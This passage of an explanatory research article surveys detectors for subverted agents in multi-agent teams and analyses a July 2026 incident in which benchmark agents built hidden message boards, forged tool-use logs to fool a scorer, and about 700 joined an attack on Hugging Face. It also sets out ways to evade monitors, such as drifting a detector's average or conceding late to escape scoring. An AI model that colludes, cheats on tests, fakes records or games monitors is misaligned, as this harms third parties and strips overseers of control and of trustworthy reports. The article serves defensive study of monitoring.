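| Chase | 91%, 0.843 | 31%, 0.653 | 99%, 0.988 | 88%, 0.968 |
| Chase with forests and food | 66%, 0.677 | 27%, 0.884 | 90%, 0.992 | 69%, 0.912 |
| Ten pistons moving a ball | 18%, 0.997 | 9%, 0.581 | 91%, 0.907 | 61%, 0.876 |

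Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can partly avoid detection. The results from the piston task fit this conclusion, but those from the chase with forests and food don't. In the chase, random actions cut the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4, and the detector did only moderately better than chance at detecting them. That loss is about two thirds of the loss from the worst attack, which cut the reward to 26.7, although they call it negligible.

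The random attacker's results also show how far the trained attackers were from optimal. In the ordinary chase, the random attacker did slightly more harm than the more cautious trained attacker and was harder to detect, even though it used no information about the detector. Among the robots carrying a package, the more cautious trained attacker was easier to detect than the less cautious one. This may be partly because training penalised each step's distance from the expected score, while the alarm depends on running totals. An operator who treated these trained attackers as the worst case would have underestimated the risk.

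The group also subverted two agents at once in two of the tasks. The AUC for detecting both was at least 0.983, but the only attacks tested were the ordinary action attack and random actions. Nobody trained a pair to evade detection together, which is the case covered by the linear limits on colluding agents.

All these results depend on seeing the suspect's actions directly. Kazari and colleagues also tried a method in which each agent looks for anomalies only in its own observations. Its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.61 in the two tasks they report, even against the ordinary action attack. In these tasks, an agent's effects on its teammates were almost useless for detection without the equations that a linear filter uses.

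### Comparing traffic lights with each other

*BARD-MARL* compares the agents with one another, so it doesn't need predictors trained on honest runs. Each agent controls one set of traffic lights in a simulated grid of 25 or 100 intersections and has learned which neighbours' information to use. The detector analyses records of a complete run and uses two kinds of evidence.

The first kind of evidence is behaviour. The detector sorts the agents' observations into eight groups and draws a graph for each agent. Each node in the graph is a combination of an observation group and an action, and the links show how often the agent moved from one combination to the next. An agent that always does the same thing has a small, simple graph. The second kind of evidence, called trust, measures how far the agent's probabilities of using each neighbour's information are from a standard value of 0.2. An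 algorithm called an isolation forest then splits the data at random and ranks the agents by how easily these splits separate them from the others.

The tests used four scripted attacks on 10%, 20% or 30% of the agents. The table gives the average AUC for the version that puts both kinds of evidence into one isolation forest, and for trust alone.

| Attack | Both, 25 agents | Trust alone, 25 agents | Both, 100 agents | Trust alone, 100 agents |
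|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted queue readings | 0.636 | 0.719 | 0.571 | 0.331 |
| Random sensor noise | 0.488 | 0.538 | 0.541 | 0.348 |
| Lights stuck in one phase | 0.592 | 0.289 | 0.905 | 0.340 |
| Several lights forced into the same phase | 0.607 | 0.324 | 0.889 | 0.341 |

The best single result was an AUC of 0.982, with 100 agents and 10% of them subverted. On the smaller grid, the average over all attacks was 0.581, compared with 0.523 for random flagging. Attacks that force a light into a fixed phase were detected better on the larger grid, probably because a larger number of honest agents gives a better picture of normal behaviour.

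An AUC well below 0.5 means that the subverted agents looked more trustworthy than the honest ones. For trust alone, this happened with all four attacks on the larger grid but only two on the smaller one. Whether an operator should reverse the trust signal therefore depends on the attack and the size of the grid, which the operator may not know how to account for in advance.

Even where the detector works well, many of the agents it flags have not been subverted. It is given the true share of subverted agents and flags that share of the team. With 10% subverted, about three quarters of the flagged agents were actually subverted in the best results for 100 agents, and about half in the best results for 25. Cutting communication with the flagged agents didn't reliably improve traffic, and in one test with sensor noise it made traffic significantly worse.

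*BARD-MARL* includes no attacker that knows the detector. Such an attacker could make its light change phases about as often as the other lights, but at the wrong times. It would still have to match the detector's other features, such as rewards and observations, so it is hard to say how well this would work.

### Conditions that the experiments keep fixed

The simulations provide several conditions that the linear theorems assume but that a working team may lack. The way the table matches these conditions to the theorems' assumptions is an interpretation.

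| What the experiments keep fixed | Corresponding linear assumption | What can go wrong in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns after training ends | Constant weights | Honest learning causes false alarms |
| The predictors learn from honest runs | A known table A | An agent that was subverted from the start looks normal |
| One or two subverted agents, or a known share | A known maximum number | Several agents hide together, or the operator flags too many |
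| Someone sees every suspect's actions | Enough connectivity | Nobody sees the subverted agent act |
| An action looks the same to everyone | Identical broadcasts | An agent sends different private messages to different teammates |
| The simulator moves all agents in step | Synchronous updates | A delayed action meets the wrong prediction |

The two papers by Kazari and colleagues rely on training runs in which the agents are honest. *BARD-MARL* relies on most of the team being honest during the run itself and on knowing the number of dishonest agents.

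The zero dynamics of a linear network let researchers calculate its blind spots from equations, but nobody can do this for a neural predictor. Researchers therefore search for a neural predictor's blind spots by training attackers, and the results for the random attacker show how much such a search can miss. A predictor that is retrained as the team learns would also be vulnerable to the slow attacks that the adaptive control chart mostly failed to detect.

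### Good performance without finding the culprit

A team can sometimes limit the damage from subverted agents without knowing which ones they are. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* studies a central planner that assigns an action to every agent. A fixed group of agents, unknown to the planner, sees the plan and may take actions other than those assigned. The planner sees the resulting state and reward but not the actions the agents took, and it never tries to identify the group.

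The planner aims for a policy with a high *security value*, which is the reward the policy still earns if the subverted agents do as much harm as they can. Its *security regret* is the sum, over all episodes, of the difference between the best possible security value and that of the policy it used. Suppose the best policy guarantees a reward of 8 per episode and the planner's policy guarantees 5. If the attacker holds back and the team earns 7, the regret for that episode is still 3, of which 1 is reward the team failed to earn and 2 is harm the attacker could have done but didn't. The paper calls the second part the *response gap*.

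With K episodes of H steps, S possible states and A possible joint actions, the guarantee is

```
expected security regret ≤ C(K) + expected total response gap
```

where C(K) grows like H²S√(AK), apart from logarithmic factors. If the attacker always does its worst, the response gap is zero and the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero as 1/√K. An attacker that does harm openly therefore teaches the planner how to limit it.

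No algorithm can remove the response gap, even if it knows who is subverted. Here is a new example with the same structure as the paper's proof. An honest robot can carry a load by a north or a south route, and a subverted robot can block one of them. As long as the subverted robot blocks neither, every delivery succeeds and the planner can't learn which route is safe. So in one of the two possible cases, north vulnerable or south vulnerable, the planner must choose the vulnerable route at least half the time on average. Identifying the subverted robot doesn't solve this unless the operator can also remove it.

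The guarantee requires a lot of computation and, at least in the proof, a very large number of episodes. In each episode, the planner must solve an optimisation problem for which the paper gives no efficient algorithm. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the size of the team, so 25 traffic lights with two phases each have about 34 million. With ten states, ten steps and four agents that each have two actions, the bound calculated from the paper's formula is uninformative until about 360 billion episodes. Worst-case bounds like this are often very loose, so the planner might learn much faster in practice, but the paper includes no experiment to show it.

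The planner also needs access to the true state and reward. This method would not have helped in the earlier example of hidden debt, because the subverted agent falsified the figures a planner would learn from.

The benefit of identifying a subverted agent depends on what the operator can do next. Suppose an honest team earns a reward of 10 per episode, the best policy guarantees 2 with a subverted agent still in the team, and the team would earn 7 without that agent. Removing the agent then raises the reward by up to 5 per episode. If the agent has only a minor role and the best policy already guarantees 9, removing it gains nothing and may lose the team useful work. A wrong accusation does more harm, because the team loses an honest member and keeps the subverted one.

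## Detection in language-model teams and the July 2026 incident

A monitor has more evidence about a team of language models than about a team of simulated robots, because the models' messages are readable text and an operator who runs the models can also record their internal activity. Researchers have built detectors that use each kind of evidence and tested them against planted attackers. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents misbehaved together, although nobody had planted an attacker among them.

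### An average of honest activations

In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) present AcMAS, a detector that reads activations. When an agent finishes a response, AcMAS takes the activations of the last layer at the last word, a long list of numbers h. It compares them with μ, the average of such lists over runs without an attack:

```
δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)
```

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. AcMAS raises an alarm if δ exceeds 0.12, a threshold the researchers set using labelled examples of honest and attacked agents.

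The attackers put misleading text into an agent's prompt, falsified the output of its tools, or added false entries to its memory. In the main tests, up to 40% of the agents were under attack. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, AcMAS flagged 92–95% of the attacked agents and 4–7% of the honest ones. It was about equally accurate with three other models and in teams of 8 to 80 agents.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a large team. If one of 80 agents is subverted and AcMAS checks them all, it will flag about four honest agents along with the subverted one, and do so again in the next round.

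The rate also depends on μ matching the current task. When Xu and colleagues built μ from 100 runs on commonsense questions and then switched the team to tasks with software tools, AcMAS flagged every honest response. Adding 100 honest runs of the new task to the average made no difference, and the false-alarm rate fell to 7% only after 300. Discarding the old runs is quicker because 50 to 100 new ones are then enough, but the operator has to notice that the task has changed and be sure that the new runs are honest.

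It is also unclear whether AcMAS recognises misbehaviour or only a difference in instructions. In the published example of a memory attack, the attacked agent, unlike the others, is told to answer from the supplied documents and convince its teammates. An honest agent with true documents and the same instructions might have similar activations, but the experiments don't include one.

None of the attackers tried to evade AcMAS, and Xu and colleagues call adaptive attacks an open problem. In teams that work in rounds, AcMAS updates μ by mixing in the activations of agents that have just passed the check. An attacker that stays slightly below the threshold also passes and pulls μ toward itself, much as the slow sleeper did with the adaptive control chart. Xu and colleagues suggest updating μ only with responses that the detector classes as honest, but their update rule already does that.

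They also tested G-Safeguard, an older detector that works on text alone and learns from labelled examples which patterns of messages in the graph indicate an attacker. When the agents moved in rounds, it flagged about 80% of the attacked agents and 23% of the honest ones, averaged over five tests. When they worked at their own pace, it flagged 51% and 48%, so it barely distinguished the two groups. Late messages can mislead it, as they do the filters for linear networks.

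### Scoring messages by their effect on the group's answer

*Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that needs only the messages. A separate language model judges each message from agent i to agent j. It gives the message g = 1 if it contributed to j's next response, 0 if it had little effect, and −1 if j contradicted it. In the last round, an agent scores 1 if its answer is the same as the group's final answer and −1 if not. The detector then works backwards through the earlier rounds:

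```
score(i) = average over recipients j of  g(i, j) × score(j)
```

It averages each agent's scores, which range from −1 to 1, over all rounds and flags an agent whose average differs from the others' by at least 1.5.

Suppose one of five agents argues for a wrong answer, and the other four reject it and agree on the right one. The attacker scores −1. Each honest agent scores 1, even for its messages to the attacker, because being contradicted by an agent with a negative score counts in its favour. The gap is 2, so the detector flags the attacker. But it would calculate the same scores if the lone agent were right and the other four wrong, because it measures agents against the group's answer rather than the correct one.

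Wu and colleagues tested the detector on a flat team of five agents and a hierarchy of five agents with two evaluators. With GPT-4o and five types of attack, such as misreading the question on purpose or copying another agent's message with small changes, it found the attacker in 92% of cases in the flat team and 93% in the hierarchy. The rates were almost the same when they kept changing the layout, the attack and the attacked agents. They set the detector's threshold to 1.5 because that value worked best in their experiments, so detection rates would probably be somewhat lower elsewhere.

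The study measured the harm from false alarms only indirectly. Without an attack, the detector changed the flat team's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.89 and the hierarchy's from 0.87 to 0.89. False accusations therefore did little damage, but every agent could answer these exam questions alone. Cutting off an honest agent does more harm when only that agent has seen the relevant file.

No attacker in these tests was designed to evade the scoring, though evading it looks easy. In a three-round discussion, an attacker could argue for the wrong answer twice and then give in. By the formula above, its average would be −1/3 and the others' would be 1, a gap of 1.33, so it would stay in the team and could try again on the next question. This calculation is new and assumes that the others rejected the attacker's first two messages.

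### Questioning agents that hide their intentions

In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study attackers that never write anything obviously harmful. All the agents run on the same language model, in a centralised, decentralised or layered team. Like an ordinary user, the monitor can read the task and the agents' messages but not their instructions.

One attacker keeps recommending a safe but inferior solution. Another gradually shifts the discussion to a different question, and a third presents false claims as common knowledge. The last one delays the team with unnecessary checks, which can greatly increase the cost even if the final answer is correct. An honest agent with an ordinary weakness could do any of these things, so an operator would normally tolerate them. The delaying attacker is perhaps the easiest to limit, because the harm shows up in the bill and a spending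 cap works whatever the agent's motives are.

The detector, AgentXposed, asks the agents increasingly pointed questions. It combines a personality questionnaire with an interrogation method meant to bring out concealed intentions, and tracks how each agent influences the others. It was one of the methods Wu and colleagues compared with their own. In their flat team, average accuracy under five attacks was 0.78 without a defence, 0.84 with AgentXposed and 0.88 with their own method. Developers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the difference between the two defences may mean little.

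A subverted agent can defeat the questions, as it can an active monitor's test signals, by answering as an honest agent would. That may be easy here because all the agents share one model, so a subverted agent can write what it would have written without its secret instructions. Xie and colleagues designed their attackers to seem natural in discussion, not to pass this questionnaire.

The table compares the four detectors. The last column is an interpretation of how each one works, not a published result.

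| Detector | What it compares an agent with | Needs internals | An honest agent it might flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | Average activations from attack-free runs | Yes | One with a new kind of task |
| G-Safeguard | Labelled examples of attacked teams | No | One whose messages arrive late |
| Wu and colleagues' scoring | The other agents and the group's final answer | No | One that is right when the others are wrong |
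| AgentXposed | An expected personality and a pattern of influence | No | One that is unusually cautious |

### What internal measurements add to the theory

The simulation argument for the three-node line assumes that the monitor receives only messages. If it also receives activations, the argument no longer applies, because node 2 can copy an honest agent's messages without having an honest agent's activations. In terms of total variation, with all distances between honest and subverted behaviour,

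```
TV(messages) ≤ TV(messages and activations) ≤ 1
```

A perfect simulation makes the first term zero, but the second can still be anything from zero to one, depending on where the deception takes place.

Suppose node 2 is a language model that reads node 3's real report of a penalty clause and has secret instructions to write that there was none. The model has to process both the report and the instructions, so its activations may well reflect them. If an intruder instead deletes the clause before node 2 reads the report, node 2 does its job honestly on a false input, and its activations are the same as those of an honest agent that received the same text. The second term is then zero, and no detector that reads only node 2's messages and activations can detect the deletion.

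AcMAS did detect agents with false memories and false tool outputs, but that does not necessarily contradict this. The published examples contain either an instruction unrelated to the task or a claim that could conflict with what the model learned in training, such as a wrong date for Groundhog Day. Such a conflict could affect the model's activations, but a plausible false bank balance doesn't create one.

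No theorem guarantees a gap even when the deception takes place inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor that inspectors could not find even with full access to the weights. AcMAS also reduces thousands of activations to one distance, so an attacker can differ from an honest agent in many ways while staying close to the average. Operators who rent a model through another company's interface usually can't record its activations.

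### Seven hundred agents and an attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a specified weakness in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in complete isolation. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. By 13 July they had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

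The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues understand from OpenAI that it ran no such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this imagined scorer worked.

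About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. They count as subverted under the definition used here because they pursued a goal other than the operator's, even though no outside adversary had compromised them.

### Links that the operator did not draw

The connectivity bounds assume the graph is known, and the operator of a language-model team normally knows it from the configuration. In ExploitGym, the intended graph had no links. But the agents installed software from the same internal store, where each could see traces of the others' activity. They turned these traces into a message board that any of them could read, so the actual graph was closer to one in which every agent is linked to every other.

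Removing the board left agents able to build another. According to OpenAI's account in the report, agents had already used the store to leave messages in June, and OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July. The first agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some were exchanging messages again. The agent that founded the main board a few hours later did not know about that exchange and had the idea independently. Other agents used different parts of the store or outside services.

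A hidden link can make the calculated bounds wrong in either direction. In the three-node line, a secret channel between nodes 1 and 3 would let node 1 discover that node 2 is lying, which is impossible in the graph as drawn. But a secret channel between two subverted agents would let them keep a shared simulation consistent. An operator using the bounds should therefore draw a link wherever one agent can write something another can read, including shared caches, files and logs. Even that graph would miss any link the agents create by breaking into another system.

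The hidden links were easy to find once somebody knew the board's location. A simple text search for it found 1,196 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators reviewed. A monitor also didn't need statistics of honest behaviour to judge the links, because an isolated agent should send no messages to other agents, so a single message proves a violation. The first sign of trouble was an outage on 4 July, before the main board existed, when the agents' activity overloaded the store. The outage led to a security investigation.

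### More than half the group

The bounds also assume that only a limited number of members misbehave. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board (58%) joined the attack. In the linear theory, members of an incomplete network with connectivity k can be sure of identifying at most ⌊(k−1)/2⌋ malicious agents. With 1,200 nodes, such a network has connectivity of at most 1,198, so the limit is at most 598. Agreement over private channels tolerates at most 399. The linear limit disappears only if every agent hears every other directly, and even then the guarantee requires a known linear rule.

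Even 58% understates the problem for a detector that compares agents with their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part, so a detector looking for unusual behaviour would have flagged those that didn't. A predictor like that of Kazari and colleagues, trained on such agents, would give joining, the most likely action, a log ratio of zero, and refusing a log ratio of about ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2.

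A copy of the model would have been no better as a reference. Such a copy is normally the best possible description of an honest agent, but it would probably have predicted that an agent in this situation would join. The agents behaved as the model usually does, but against their operator's wishes. A rule such as "no messages between agents" describes what the operator wants, while a reference learned from behaviour describes only what the model usually does.

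### Why copies fail together

A limit on the number of misbehaving agents is easiest to justify if agents fail independently. Suppose a team of ten can tolerate three subverted agents and each has a 5% chance of being subverted. If the failures are independent, the chance that four or more are subverted is about 0.1%. If instead a single cause subverts all ten agents 5% of the time and none otherwise, each agent's risk is the same, but the team exceeds its limit about 50 times as often.

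Copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same text because they have the same training. The ExploitGym agents had other reasons to act alike, since they also had similar tasks and the same false belief about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed far too brief to make sense alone, and suggest that this is because they were copies of the same or similar models. Agents also came up with some of the same ideas independently. For example, at least two invented personal mailboxes on the board.

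After one agent confirmed a first way in, the finding spread through the agents' communication, and the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents gave each other assignments, and to get results that would help the others, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task. One researcher at OpenAI pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, but the investigators did not examine whether this training explains the agents' behaviour.

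The linear theory's higher limit for faulty agents applies only if those agents don't coordinate. The agents in the July 2026 incident started separately, with nobody directing them, but soon organised themselves. They adopted signed messages after one of them accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by 13 July. Signatures protect honest team members from a traitor, but they are just as useful to a group working against its operator.

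Using several different models should make shared failures rarer. The incident gives little evidence of how much rarer, because the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that also took part came from the same developer as the other agents and had the same kind of tasks.

### Records and monitors that may fail too

The earlier argument that a complete log defeats the simulation assumes that the log is genuine. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain faked records of tool use, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed the agents preparing them. A more thorough forgery would have been harder to find. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but the same technique would also mislead a human monitor. An operator who relies on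 logs therefore needs to record them somewhere the agents can't reach.

Most transcripts were far too long to read, so Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. They didn't catch the model lying, but aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. It often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an action was malicious, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first had made the action look too serious, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. When a monitor runs on the same model as the agents it monitors, its failures can be correlated with theirs.

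### How far one case can be generalised

Unlike the attackers in the theorems, the agents in this incident wrote openly about cheating, in their reasoning and on the board, and made little effort to look honest to a human reader. The case therefore provides no evidence about how often a monitor would catch an agent that tries to hide from it. The incident also became known because an outside company could see the damage, so groups of agents that coordinated more quietly would be missing from the record.

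The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, the research model was not intended for release, and many of the tasks could not be solved honestly. The agents were not a team with a common job, so nobody can compare their behaviour with what an honest team would have done. A group of office assistants running on one model might never develop similar behaviour.

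The record is incomplete. The investigators estimate that their transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and their categories and counts come largely from AI analysis that they could only partly check. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed on the questions with the investigators. It could also redact non-public information, though the investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope, so the investigators did not report which detectors were running in July or what they recorded.
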